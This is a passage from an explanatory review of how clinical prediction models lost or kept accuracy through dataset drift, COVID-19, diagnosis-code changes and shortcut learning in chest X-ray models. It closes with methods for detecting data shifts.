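A newer study of the same task reached a different conclusion about retraining than the Munich study. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, used 589,310 emergency visits to a hospital in Perth, Western Australia. They trained a model on data from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on each quarter from 2018 to 2023. They kept one version fixed and refitted two others on all earlier data, one every three months and the other every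 six.

| Version | Average AUROC | Average daily error in beds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.875 | 7.4 |
| Refitted every six months | 0.893 | 4.0 |
| Refitted every three months | 0.892 | 4.5 |

The fixed model performed worst in the first quarter of 2022, when Western Australia had its first major COVID-19 wave. Refitting throughout the pandemic did not visibly harm performance, and the refitted models' advantage over the fixed model grew with time. The two refitting schedules did not differ significantly.

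Much of the contrast with Munich is probably due to the amount of new data. The Perth hospital admitted about 5,600 emergency patients in an average quarter, while the Munich models had 22 new deaths to learn from. The risk in Perth may even have been adapting too slowly rather than retraining too early. Bed errors rose over the years even in the refitted versions, and Williams and colleagues suggest that recent changes were still a small part of a training set that went back to 2016.

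Rahmani, Thapa and colleagues also judged, in *Assessing the effects of data drift on the performance of machine learning* (2023), that retraining sepsis models every couple of months would probably be adequate. They worked for Dascena, which sells a sepsis model.

### Rarer outcomes among US veterans

The US Veterans Health Administration uses the Care Assessment Needs score to estimate each patient's risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated the score for more than five million veterans each December from 2016 to 2020. Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, the share who were hospitalized or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. They link the decline to the pandemic and estimate that it added 18,288 false alarms.

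The score's top tenth came to include fewer veterans who went into hospital or died, mostly because that outcome became rarer. In 2016, about 38 of every 1,000 veterans had the outcome, and 18 of them were among the 100 with the highest scores. By the last year, only 30 of every 1,000 had it. If the same share of them had been in the top 100, there would have been 14, and the actual number was almost exactly that. AUROC also stayed stable. A team that follows up the top 100 would still find fewer people who need help, but retraining the model could not fix this.

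The timing also weakens the link with the pandemic. Precision was 18.4% for the December 2018 scores and 15.7% for the December 2019 scores, so most of the fall had happened by then. The 90 days after December 2019 ended in March 2020, so the pandemic could have affected only the last weeks.

### Models that held up

*Clostridioides difficile* is a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea and spreads in hospitals. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes a University of Michigan model that estimates each day which inpatients will develop the infection. The researchers trained it on 175,934 hospital stays from 2013 to 2017. Its AUROC was 0.778 for the year to June 2020 and 0.783 for the following year, using data from the same research database for both years.

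A gain of 0.005 is far too small to distinguish from chance, with 157 infections in the first year and 188 in the second. The first year also includes the first four months of the pandemic. In comparisons of individual months of 2019 and 2020, the model generally did better during COVID-19, except in April, when there were few cases.

Ötles and colleagues suggest that the pandemic made the task easier. To catch the infection in hospital, a patient must be susceptible, for instance because of recent antibiotics, and must also be exposed to the bacterium there. Hospital records capture susceptibility fairly well but exposure badly. When staff took more precautions against contact, fewer patients would have caught the bacterium on the ward. A larger share of the remaining cases would have been people who brought it with them, and for these patients the model only has to recognise susceptibility.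 The researchers did not test this hypothesis by working out where each patient was infected.

The model still ranked patients about as well as before, but its calibration got worse. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for an infection, 0 for none), rose from 0.163 to 0.186, where lower is better. Both values are poor for such a rare infection, since a model that gave every patient a risk of 0.6% would have scored about 0.006. The scores were never usable as literal probabilities, and hospitals would use the model only for ranking, so the pandemic did little harm to its usefulness.

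*From microbial dynamics to risk prediction*, a 2026 study of hospital-acquired infections among rehabilitation patients, also found stable performance. A model trained on patients from 2018 and 2019 had an AUROC of about 0.708 on patients from 2020 to 2025. The main inputs and the infection rate had not changed significantly.

The broadest evidence of stability comes from two German hospitals, a community hospital and a specialist centre for heart disease and diabetes. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained separate models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at each hospital. The training data ended in 2017 at the community hospital and in 2018 at the heart centre.

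| Hospital and condition | AUROC 2019 | AUROC 2020 | AUROC 2021 | Flagged 2019 | Flagged 2020 | Flagged 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community, kidney injury | 0.904 | 0.898 | 0.907 | 22.6% | 23.5% | 26.6% |
| Community, delirium | 0.969 | 0.972 | 0.962 | 11.6% | 13.4% | 15.4% |
| Community, sepsis | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.956 | 13.1% | 14.7% | 17.2% |
| Heart centre, kidney injury | 0.908 | 0.915 | 0.914 | 32.7% | 34.4% | 32.8% |
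| Heart centre, delirium | 0.947 | 0.944 | 0.936 | 20.6% | 21.3% | 20.5% |
| Heart centre, sepsis | 0.974 | 0.981 | 0.984 | 12.8% | 12.5% | 12.8% |

None of the year-to-year changes in AUROC was statistically significant. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis at the community hospital, and slightly for sepsis at the heart centre. The researchers suspect that the labels caused these shifts, because they identified delirium and sepsis from the diagnosis codes that staff entered at discharge. They identified kidney injury from laboratory values, and its calibration did not shift.

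Alerts at the community hospital began rising before the pandemic. The sepsis model flagged 11.9% of patients in 2018 and 17.2% in 2021, although 1.7% had sepsis in both years. Even if the model had caught every case, at most about 14% of the patients it flagged in 2018 and 10% in 2021 would have had sepsis. Alerts probably rose because staff recorded more observations about each patient every year, which gave the model more chances to flag someone. A hospital that compared only 2019 and 2020 could easily have attributed the increase to COVID-19.

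These tests were less demanding than the conditions in which the Epic model was used in spring 2020. Yearly averages can hide a few weeks of poor performance, and the models made their predictions at the end of each stay, with the whole record available. Most of the researchers worked for Dedalus, which develops such models.

### Changes in codes and data feeds

An administrative change can degrade a model's performance as much as the pandemic did. In October 2015, US hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10, the next version of the international diagnosis codes. *AI Gone Astray* (Yang, Karstens and colleagues, 2022), a technical supplement to an investigation by the medical news site STAT, measured the effect on sepsis models for intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital.

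Commercial sepsis models are not public, so the team built its own from the types of input that Epic and Dascena were known to use. The team trained them on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on patients from later years. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Model and inputs | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, Epic-style inputs | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
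| The same without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Logistic regression, Epic-style inputs | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| The same without diagnosis codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
| Neural network, vital signs and age only | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |

The first network identified diabetes, heart failure and other long-term illnesses by their old codes. After the switch it could no longer find them, and by the last period it ranked patients hardly better than guessing. Its loss of 0.20 was several times larger than the first-wave losses in Munich and Southampton. The network without the codes lost only 0.045. When the team trained and tested on a mixture of all years, the codes raised the network's AUROC only from 0.783 to 0.787.

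The codes did not explain the whole decline, since logistic regression lost about 0.08 with or without them. A missing diagnosis removes one term from a weighted sum, while a network may respond unpredictably to a combination of inputs absent from its training data. These results come from reconstructions, so they do not measure how far the commercial products declined. A hospital could also have retrained its model after the switch.

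Staff also began to take laboratory samples later in a patient's stay. The study's definition of sepsis depends on when doctors order antibiotics and samples, so part of the shift in average recorded onset, from 9 to 12 hours after admission, came from the labeling rather than from changes in the patients.

*Evaluating Model Performance* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) cites research in which models predicting death in intensive care suddenly lost accuracy around the time a hospital changed its record system in 2008.

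Live data can also differ from the cleaned records that researchers use. Ötles and colleagues ran their *C. difficile* model every day during the pandemic year, with the scores hidden from staff. Its AUROC was 0.767 on the live feed and 0.783 when they later took the same patients' data from the research database. The feed failed on 10 of 356 days, and it handled medication records and ward locations differently from the database. In the first half of the year, using the database version of patients' past medications, with all other data still from the live feed, raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787. The overall gap was not statistically significant, but it was larger than any effect of the pandemic on the model's ranking of patients.

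## Models built to predict and diagnose COVID-19

Researchers built hundreds of new models from the records of COVID-19 patients, some to diagnose the disease and others to predict who would die or need intensive care. The studies behind them were mostly small and hurried, many used unrepresentative patients, and accuracy usually fell when other researchers tested the models. Outdated training data cannot explain these problems, because the new models were trained on COVID-19 patients, unlike the hospital models that lost accuracy in spring 2020, which had learned from patients treated before the pandemic.

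### The living review

*Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) is a "living" review, updated as new studies appeared. The first version appeared on 7 April 2020, less than a month after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. The final update, from 2022, covers research up to February 2021. In total, the reviewers screened 126,978 titles and found 412 studies describing 731 models or validations. Each external validation counts as a separate entry, so one model can appear several times.

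Of the 731 entries, 125 were diagnostic. The last update excluded these because tests for the virus had become widely available. Of the 606 prognostic entries, 593 predicted what would happen to people who already had COVID-19, and 13 predicted which members of the general public were at risk.

At least two reviewers independently assessed each study with PROBAST, a checklist for judging the risk of bias in prediction research. It covers four areas: which patients the study included, how it measured the predictors, how it defined the outcome, and how it analysed the data. A high risk in any one area makes the overall risk high. A high-risk rating means that the reported accuracy is probably too good, but it does not prove that the model is inaccurate.

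The reviewers rated 545 of the 606 prognostic entries (90%) at high risk of bias, mostly because of problems in the analysis. They rated 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk.

| PROBAST area | Entries at high risk of bias | Share of 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 107 | 18% |
| Predictors | 27 | 4% |
| Outcome | 106 | 17% |
| Analysis | 530 | 87% |

A quarter of the entries (151) were at low risk of bias in every area except the analysis. Wynants and colleagues conclude that better statistics could have avoided these problems, but that is only partly true, because the most common fault was having too few patients (408 entries, 67%). In 338 entries (56%), researchers evaluated the model's performance incompletely or with unsuitable measures. Many also handled missing data poorly (48%) or did not properly correct for overfitting (41%). For 96 entries, nobody had validated the model, even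 on held-back data from the same hospital.

Among studies at low risk of bias, the C index (another name for AUROC) was between 0.77 and 0.93 for newly developed models and between 0.56 and 0.78 in external validations. The two ranges describe mostly different models, so the difference between them does not show that the same models lost accuracy on new patients. The higher range comes from seven new models. The lower one comes entirely from *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults* (Gupta, Marks and colleagues, 2020), a study of 411 patients in London. Only one model, by Carr and colleagues, contributes to both ranges, and the London study used an earlier version of it.

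### Too few patients

Studies that developed a prognostic model had a median of 414 patients and a median of 74 patients with the outcome. With so few cases, a model fits chance patterns as well as real ones. If three of the four patients with a rare blood type happened to die, the model would predict a higher risk of death for that blood type. This is called overfitting, and it makes models overestimate high risks and underestimate low ones.

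A simple formula estimates how much of a model's apparent strength comes from chance:

S = 1 − p/LR

Here p is the number of predictors. LR is the likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures how much better the model fits its own training data than a model that gives every patient the same risk. A predictor with no real link to the outcome still raises LR by about 1 on average, because fitting always picks up some chance patterns, so 20 such predictors would produce an LR of about 20. S is the share of LR left after subtracting the part expected by chance, which is about p. Statisticians call S a shrinkage factor because multiplying the model's weights by it shrinks them to a more realistic size.

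Suppose a team fits a model with 20 predictors to 414 patients, 74 of whom died, and gets a likelihood-ratio statistic (LR) of 49. The shrinkage factor is then S = 1 − 20/49 = 0.59, so the fitted effects are about 1.7 times as strong as they should be. The average risk of death in this group is 18%. For a patient whose fitted log-odds of death are 2 above the average, the fitted model predicts a risk of 62%, and the shrunken model predicts about 42%. For a patient 2 below the average, the predictions are 3% and 6%. A doctor who used the fitted model to choose whom to send home would therefore send home patients whose risk is about twice what it predicted.

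More patients would solve the problem. The usual target for S is 0.9 or above, according to *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*. With 20 predictors, that requires an LR of 200. In the example, the LR is 49, of which 20 comes from chance and 29 from real differences between patients. Recruiting more patients increases the real part in proportion to their number, but the chance part stays at 20. The real part would have to reach 180, which takes about 2,600 patients, six times as many as the team had.

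The count p includes every predictor the team considered, even those it later dropped. If researchers look at 20 blood tests and keep the five that best distinguish patients who died from those who survived, p is still 20, because choosing the best five also fits the model to chance patterns in the data. A published model with five predictors can therefore be more overfitted than it looks.

The formula is an approximation. *An evaluation of sample size requirements for developing risk prediction models* notes that it should be valid when a model's ranking ability is modest and its predictors follow a normal distribution. There had been little evidence on how far its result is from the best possible factor, so Pate, Martin and Riley (2026) ran simulations to check it in *Agreement between heuristic shrinkage factor and optimal shrinkage factors in logistic regression*.

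### Patients left out

Many COVID-19 studies ended while some of their patients were still in hospital, and some researchers simply dropped these patients, which biases a model because they differ from the rest. Suppose a hospital has put 20 patients on ventilators. By the day of the analysis, 8 have died, 2 have gone home and 10 are still on ventilators. If the researchers count only the 10 patients who died or went home, the death rate is 80%. If 4 of the other 10 later die, the true rate is 60%. A model fitted only to the patients who had died or gone home would overestimate the risk of death for patients on ventilators.

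Excluding patients whose outcome is not yet known can make the overall death rate too high or too low, depending on whether patients tend to die sooner or later than others recover. Across the studies in the living review, between 8% and 46% of hospital patients died. Wynants and colleagues attribute part of this spread to these exclusions, and part to differences in follow-up, admission rules and treatment. They recommend measuring outcomes within a fixed period, such as death within 30 days, and using methods that include patients whose outcome is not yet known.

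Hu and colleagues, who built a mortality model at Tongji Hospital in Wuhan, deliberately left out patients who went straight to intensive care and patients who stayed less than seven days. The model therefore had no examples of people who died or recovered within a week. Doctors cannot know on the day of admission how long a patient will stay, so they could not apply the seven-day rule before using the model.

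Early in the pandemic there were too few COVID-19 admissions to train on, so 8 of the 13 models for the general public predicted other outcomes, such as admission for pneumonia or influenza, on the assumption that the same people would be at risk from COVID-19. One source of this data was US Medicare claims from 2015 and 2016. These models were the most exposed to dataset shift because they were trained on other diseases in other years.

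### Missing calibration

Researchers published calibration plots for only 156 of the 606 entries (26%). Most reported the C index, which can be high even when calibration is poor.

*Competing Risk Prediction of COVID-19 Hospital Mortality with Model Diagnostics* (Sabzevari, Marateb and colleagues, 2026) describes a model fitted to 1,622 patients at a Barcelona hospital and applied unchanged to 171 patients in Mexico. Its AUROC in Mexico was 0.967, close to perfect, but it predicted that 19.3% of the patients there would die, and only 7.0% did.

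The timing of the oxygen measurement probably explains part of both numbers. The model was designed to use the oxygen level at admission, but the Mexican records contained the lowest level of the whole stay. Patients who died would have had very low readings before death, which made them easy to identify. Other patients' lowest readings were worse than their admission readings, which raised the predicted risks. The AUROC is also uncertain because only 12 patients died.

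Incomplete publication made the models harder to check independently. Researchers did not give the underlying equation for 69% of the newly developed prognostic models. Many offered a chart or an online calculator instead, which lets a doctor compute one patient's risk but is awkward for testing a model on thousands of patients.

### Twenty-two models in one London hospital

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the early models were useful to a doctor admitting a new patient. They took every model from the living review that predicted death or deterioration and that they could reconstruct from its publication. Of these 22 models, 17 were specific to COVID-19 and five were older scores for patients with other illnesses. They applied all of them to 411 adults admitted to University College Hospital with COVID-19 between February and April 2020, of whom 115 died and 180 either died or needed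 breathing support beyond ordinary oxygen.

As a benchmark, the researchers also tested a few single measurements they had chosen in advance. The table compares the two best with some of the models.

| Model or measurement | Predicted outcome | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Age alone | Death in hospital | 0.76 |
| Xie | Death in hospital | 0.76 |
| REMS (older score) | Death in hospital | 0.76 |
| Hu | Death in hospital | 0.74 |
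| Yan | Death in hospital | 0.58 |
| Oxygen saturation alone | Deterioration in hospital | 0.76 |
| Zhang | Deterioration in hospital | 0.74 |
| Carr | Deterioration within 14 days | 0.78 |
| NEWS2 (older score) | Deterioration within 24 hours | 0.78 |
| Ji | Deterioration within 10 days | 0.56 |

No model was clearly better at ranking patients than age or oxygen saturation. Carr's model and NEWS2, a score that British hospitals use to spot patients who are getting worse, did slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error of about 0.05 either way. NEWS2 also had an easier task, since predictions for the next day are generally more accurate than predictions for a whole stay.

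The researchers then compared net benefit, which is the number of patients a model correctly flags minus a penalty for false alarms. The penalty depends on how many false alarms a doctor would accept to find one true case. Among 100 patients like those in London, 28 will die. If a doctor would accept four false alarms for each death foreseen, treating all 100 patients as high-risk gives a net benefit of 28 − 72/4 = 10. A model that flags 80% of those who will die and 40% of the rest gives a net benefit of 22.4 − 28.8/4 = 15.2.

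Gupta and colleagues found that no model was consistently better than age alone for predicting death, or than oxygen saturation alone for predicting deterioration, across the range of penalties they tried. They had first recalibrated every model to the London patients, so poor calibration cannot explain the result. A hospital using the models as published would have done worse, because all the COVID-19 models that gave probabilities were poorly calibrated.

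The weakest model for predicting death was an early one from Wuhan by Yan and colleagues. It is a small decision tree based on three blood tests: lactate dehydrogenase, C-reactive protein and the percentage of lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. Its AUROC in London was 0.58, with a confidence interval of 0.49 to 0.67, so it may have done no better than guessing. The tree used neither age nor oxygen saturation, the two most informative measurements in London.

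This model was at a disadvantage in the test because doctors had measured LDH in only 183 of the 411 patients. The researchers had to estimate the rest statistically, which weakens whatever information LDH carries. Xie's model also needed LDH and reached 0.76, but it includes age and oxygen saturation too.

These results come from one hospital in one wave, and the researchers could not test models that required CT scans. Still, the comparison with age is a useful test that many developers never applied. Age alone achieved an AUROC of 0.76, so a new model with the same score performs no better than age by this measure.

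### Eight models in 18 countries

Two years later, de Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger test in *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, using individual records of 46,914 hospital patients from 18 countries, up to April 2021. They chose eight mortality models, leaving out models developed on the most unrepresentative patients, and tested each one separately in every hospital group or country that had recorded the necessary inputs.

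The table shows the four models that ranked patients best. The calibration slope is the number a model's effects must be multiplied by to fit the new patients. A slope of 1 means the effects are the right size, and a slope below 1 means they are too strong. The developers' figures come from patient data they had set aside or collected elsewhere to test their own models.

| Model | Groups tested | C index, developers | C index, de Jong | Deaths observed / predicted | Calibration slope |
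|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4C Mortality Score | 6 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 1.22 |
| Wang (clinical) | 24 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Xie | 9 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| Hu | 16 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.32 |

The three models developed in China all ranked patients less well than their developers had reported, and Xie's fell the furthest. Their slopes were lower than the 0.59 in the worked example and mean that the published effects were two to three times too strong. Overfitting would produce slopes this low, and differences between patients in China and elsewhere probably also contributed.

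Xie's model shows why one measure of calibration is not enough. It predicted almost the right number of deaths overall, but its calibration slope of 0.45 means that it overestimated the risk for high-risk patients and underestimated it for low-risk patients. These errors cancelled out in the total.

The 4C Mortality Score, which British researchers developed on patients from 260 hospitals, ranked patients by risk of death as well as it had in Britain, but its predictions were less reliable. Across the six groups, 29% fewer patients died than it predicted. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths varied so much between groups that de Jong and colleagues estimate it could be anywhere from 0.21 to 2.39 in a new place. A hospital could have used the score to decide whom to see first, but would have had to adjust it to local records before telling patients their risk.

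Many hospitals could not have used these models. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* identified 144 candidates to test in low- and middle-income countries. The researchers excluded 35 for biased selection of patients or predictors and another 94 because the local records lacked the necessary measurements, such as scans or blood tests. They could not obtain the full model for 11 more, which left four.

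### The models that held up

Wynants and colleagues singled out eight models that performed adequately in studies at low risk of bias.

| Model | Patients | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| QCovid (four models) | General public in the UK | Hospital admission or death from COVID-19 |
| PRIEST | Emergency patients with suspected or confirmed COVID-19 | Death or organ support within 30 days |
| ISARIC4C Deterioration | Hospital inpatients | Breathing support, intensive care or death |
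| Carr | Hospital inpatients | Intensive care or death |
| Xie | Hospital inpatients | Death |

Two of them extend NEWS2, an existing score that uses routine observations such as breathing rate and blood pressure. PRIEST adds age, sex and how active the patient normally is, while Carr's model adds age and blood tests. Doctors had long known that the signs in NEWS2 indicate that a patient is in danger, so the developers did not need to learn this from a few hundred cases. Choosing predictors from existing knowledge also reduces the number of candidates, which keeps the part of LR that is due to chance small.

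Models for the general public drew on far more data than models of COVID-19 patients, with a median of more than 1.6 million people compared with 397. QCovid used age, ethnic group, deprivation, body mass index and existing illnesses, with separate models for men and women. When its developers tested it on people whose data they had not used to build it, it underestimated the risk for people in greatest danger. They found this by checking calibration, and recalibrating the model fixed it.

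Carr's model and the 4C Mortality Score both used lasso regression, which shrinks weights towards zero and removes weak predictors. In London, Carr's model had a calibration slope of 1.04, close to the ideal of 1. Zhang's models also used lasso, but their slopes in London were about 0.3, so the method does not guarantee good calibration.

Xie's model, which came from an early study in China, was included because of the London test, where its AUROC equalled that of age alone. Its calibration slope of 0.45 in later data from other countries makes it look much less reliable. The 4C Mortality Score, by contrast, was not among the models that the reviewers rated at low risk of bias, yet it did best in de Jong and colleagues' comparison. PROBAST is used to assess how far to trust a study's own figures, not how well the model works elsewhere.

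### Chest scans and shortcuts

Early in the pandemic, laboratory tests were slow and scarce, and many research groups tried to diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays or CT scans instead. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) reviewed this work up to 3 October 2020 in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*. They found 415 papers that looked relevant, kept 319 after checking the full texts, and then excluded most of those for poor documentation. Of the excluded deep-learning papers, 61% did not explain how the researchers chose their final model.

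The remaining 61 papers reported impressive results, with accuracies of up to 99% on X-rays, but Roberts and colleagues judged none of the models fit for clinical use. They rated 54 of the papers at high risk of bias in at least one area. Only 13 reported a test on outside data, and one of those used images that were also in its training set. A separate review, *On the role of artificial intelligence in medical imaging of COVID-19*, rated 12 of 463 papers as mature.

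Many of the problems came from the images. About half of the 61 papers used public collections to which anyone could contribute, so researchers could not be sure that a patient had COVID-19. Scans of healthy people or people with ordinary pneumonia usually came from different sources than the COVID-19 scans. Some studies compared X-rays of adults with COVID-19 to X-rays of children without it. A model can score very well on such data by recognising a child's ribcage rather than signs of the disease.

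DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) tested this suspicion in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* by training a neural network the way recent papers had. Their 408 COVID-19 images came from an online collection assembled largely from figures in scientific articles, and their 112,120 other images came from a single US hospital. A network could therefore have classified every training image correctly by learning only to tell the two sources apart, even through differences unrelated to the disease.

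The network did well on new images from the two sources it was trained on, but its predictive performance fell by half on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Training on the Spanish images and testing on the first set gave a similar loss. The ordinary and COVID-19 X-rays in the Spanish set came from the same region, but the ordinary ones came from one hospital and the COVID-19 ones from several, and the two groups were taken in different years, so the network could still learn to tell the sources apart.

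The researchers ruled out some other explanations. Simpler models lost as much accuracy, so the size of the network did not explain the loss. The journal figures might also have shown unusually obvious cases, since authors tend to publish clear examples. But the loss remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

The team then mapped the parts of each image that influenced the network's predictions. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the edges of the picture and the small markers that show which side is left or right. The style of these markers differed between the sources. Moving a marker typical of the COVID-19 images onto an ordinary X-ray raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the picture,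 where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, had a similar effect.

The network did make some use of signs of the disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained a second kind of network to make X-rays from patients with COVID-19 resemble those from patients without it, and vice versa. This second network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of COVID-19, as well as the markers and borders.

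External validation reveals this fault only if the shortcut is missing from the new data. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both sets of images. If men are more likely to have COVID-19 in both places, or if hospitals X-ray their sickest patients from the front, a network can use these facts to score well on outside data without detecting the disease. They therefore recommend examining which features a model uses as well as testing it elsewhere.

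### An X-ray tool in live use

The University of Minnesota was one of the few places to put such a model into a working hospital system and measure it there. *A Prospective Observational Study* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that scored X-rays at 12 hospitals from November 2020. The developers tried to prevent shortcuts by having the software first find the lungs in each X-ray, so that the network would learn from them and not from the image borders, and set aside unusual images for a person to check.

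The tool's accuracy depended heavily on the test.

| Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Public image collections | Above 0.95 |
| Own hospitals, July 2020 | 0.80 |
| Indiana University | 0.76 |
| Emory University | 0.72 |
| Live use, first week | 0.70 |
| Live use, weeks 8 to 19 | 0.70 |

Sun and colleagues call the result on public images unrealistic. The positive and negative images came from different collections, as in DeGrave and colleagues' experiment. The Indiana test had the same weakness in milder form, because its negative X-rays dated from 2019 and its positive ones from 2020. At Emory, the positive and negative X-rays came from the same months and the AUROC was lower, though other differences between the hospitals could also explain this.

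The task was harder in live use because the tool scored only patients whose infection status was unknown or who had tested negative so far, which removed the obvious cases. It also did worse on mild disease, which may leave no visible trace on an X-ray. Half of the patients who turned out to have COVID-19 received a score of about 0.1 or less on a scale from 0 to 1.

By early 2021, only 4.8% of the scored X-rays came from patients with COVID-19. At an AUROC of 0.70, a threshold low enough to catch 55% of cases would probably also flag about a quarter of patients without the disease. Among 1,000 patients, that would mean about 26 correct alarms and 240 false ones.

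The researchers detected no drift over the 19 weeks. When they split the X-rays from January to March 2021 into four successive periods, the AUROC was 0.69, 0.66, 0.70 and 0.74. Each period had only about 65 positive cases, so they could have missed a moderate decline. The more important drop in performance came earlier, between the developers' own tests and the first week of use.

### Later waves

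Even a sound model had to work under new conditions as the pandemic went on. Doctors learned which treatments worked, people gained immunity from infection or vaccines, and new variants of the virus replaced old ones. Each of these changes can cause concept drift.

Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, tracked a model at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, through two years of these changes. They trained it on 7,346 patients from early in the pandemic to predict 28-day survival. They tested it first on 1,889 other patients from the same period and then, unchanged, on 25,677 later patients, up to spring 2022.

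| | Early patients | Later patients |
|---|---|---|
| Died within 28 days | 22% | 11% |
| AUROC | 0.772 | 0.758 |
| AUPR (for survival) | 0.912 | 0.945 |
| Average gap between predicted and observed risk | 4.7 points | 11.9 points |

The model ranked the later patients almost as well as the early ones, but the risks it predicted were far too high. That would happen if treatment and immunity had cut every patient's odds of dying by about the same factor, so that someone with a predicted risk of 30% actually faced about 16%. The data fit this account fairly well. When Levy and colleagues repeatedly adjusted only the model's intercept, which shifts everyone's odds by the same factor, the average gap shrank to 2.1 points.

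The rise in AUPR is misleading because survival became more common, which raised the AUPR of random guessing from 0.78 to 0.89. The model's lead over random guessing shrank by more than half.

A hospital in New York could have guessed from the falling death rate that the model's risk estimates were out of date, but there was no such sign in the Barcelona data of Sabzevari and colleagues. These researchers fitted a version of their model to 1,071 patients from the first wave, March to September 2020, using age, sex, oxygen level, two blood tests and a count of other illnesses. They then applied it unchanged to patients from the next two waves.

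| | Second wave (October to December 2020) | Third wave (December 2020 to February 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 181 | 366 |
| Deaths within 45 days | 38 | 71 |
| AUROC | 0.826 | 0.782 |
| Predicted death rate | 24% | 25.5% |
| Observed death rate | 21.0% | 19.4% |

The first-wave death rate was 20.1%, so mortality hardly changed from wave to wave. The model's predictions rose because later patients had worse measurements when they arrived. In the third wave it predicted about 93 deaths but 71 occurred, a gap too large to be due to chance alone. The second-wave gap of about six deaths could easily be due to chance.

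Better treatment is a likely reason. The share of patients who received corticosteroids, which reduce deaths in severe COVID-19, rose from 46% in the first wave to 83% in the second and 91% in the third. Sabzevari and colleagues do not draw this conclusion from their own data, because hospital practice, immunity and the virus were all changing at the same time.

The AUROC was lower in the third wave than in the first, but the confidence interval ran from 0.72 to 0.84, and the researchers found no significant difference between the waves in how well the model ranked patients. Calibration fell more clearly, and training on the first two waves together did not fix it, since the model still predicted about 25% mortality for the third. The second wave had added only 181 patients to more than a thousand from the first, so the model still mostly reflected the first wave's relationship between measurements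 and risk.

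## Detecting a sudden change and updating the model

In the best-documented failures of spring 2020, people noticed the problem first. Instacart's shoppers reported empty shelves within hours, and nurses in Michigan complained of too many sepsis alerts. Models that predict deaths or loan defaults offer no such early signs because the outcomes become known only later (label delay), but software can still compare recent cases with older ones and raise an alarm if they differ. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues tested this idea on hospital records covering the first wave of the pandemic in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025).

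### The Toronto study

The records came from 143,049 patients in the general internal medicine wards of seven Toronto-area hospitals between January 2010 and August 2020. The researchers built a neural network that estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital within the next two weeks. It makes its first prediction 24 hours after admission and then a new one every day, using 91 inputs such as laboratory tests, blood transfusions and imaging reports. The researchers trained it on patients from 2010 to 2018 and treated the 2019 and 2020 records as future data.

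With 91 inputs, something is always changing, and most changes don't affect the predictions. The researchers tried several ways of condensing the inputs and several statistical tests on data they had altered by adding random noise or swapping inputs. The best summary of a patient was the model's own output. A detector that uses only the predicted risks ignores any change in the inputs that hardly affects them.

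The best test was the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar patients are within each group with how similar they are between groups:

MMD² = average similarity within the old group + average similarity within the new group − 2 × average similarity between the groups

Suppose two patients have a similarity of 1 if the model gives them the same risk and 0 if it does not. (Real versions use a score that falls gradually as the two risks move apart.) The two-group model predicts a risk of 2% for young people and 10% for old people. In a population that is 80% young, the probability that two people picked at random have the same predicted risk is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, which is also their average similarity. If the population becomes 80% old, the average similarity within the new population is also 0.68. But the average similarity between one person from each population is only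 0.32, so MMD² is 0.68 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.32 = 0.72. If the population had not changed, all three averages would be 0.68 and MMD² would be 0.

Two samples from the same population never match perfectly, so the detector has to check whether chance could explain the difference. The usual method is to pool the patients, shuffle them into two random groups and recalculate MMD many times. If only 1% of the shuffles produce a value at least as large as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation.

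Every day, the software compared patients from the latest 14 days with earlier ones. The researchers chose 14 days because the average stay was just under two weeks and because they needed enough cases to compare without detecting changes too slowly. The window still delays detection. If the patients changed completely overnight, the new kind of patient would make up 3/14 of the window after three days. MMD² grows with the square of that share, so it would have reached only 5% of its final value by then and 25% after a week.

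A shorter window would reflect a change sooner but include fewer patients. The seven hospitals in this study together averaged about 37 new patients a day, or about five each. A single hospital would collect only about 70 in two weeks, too few to detect anything but a large change.

### The shift in April 2020

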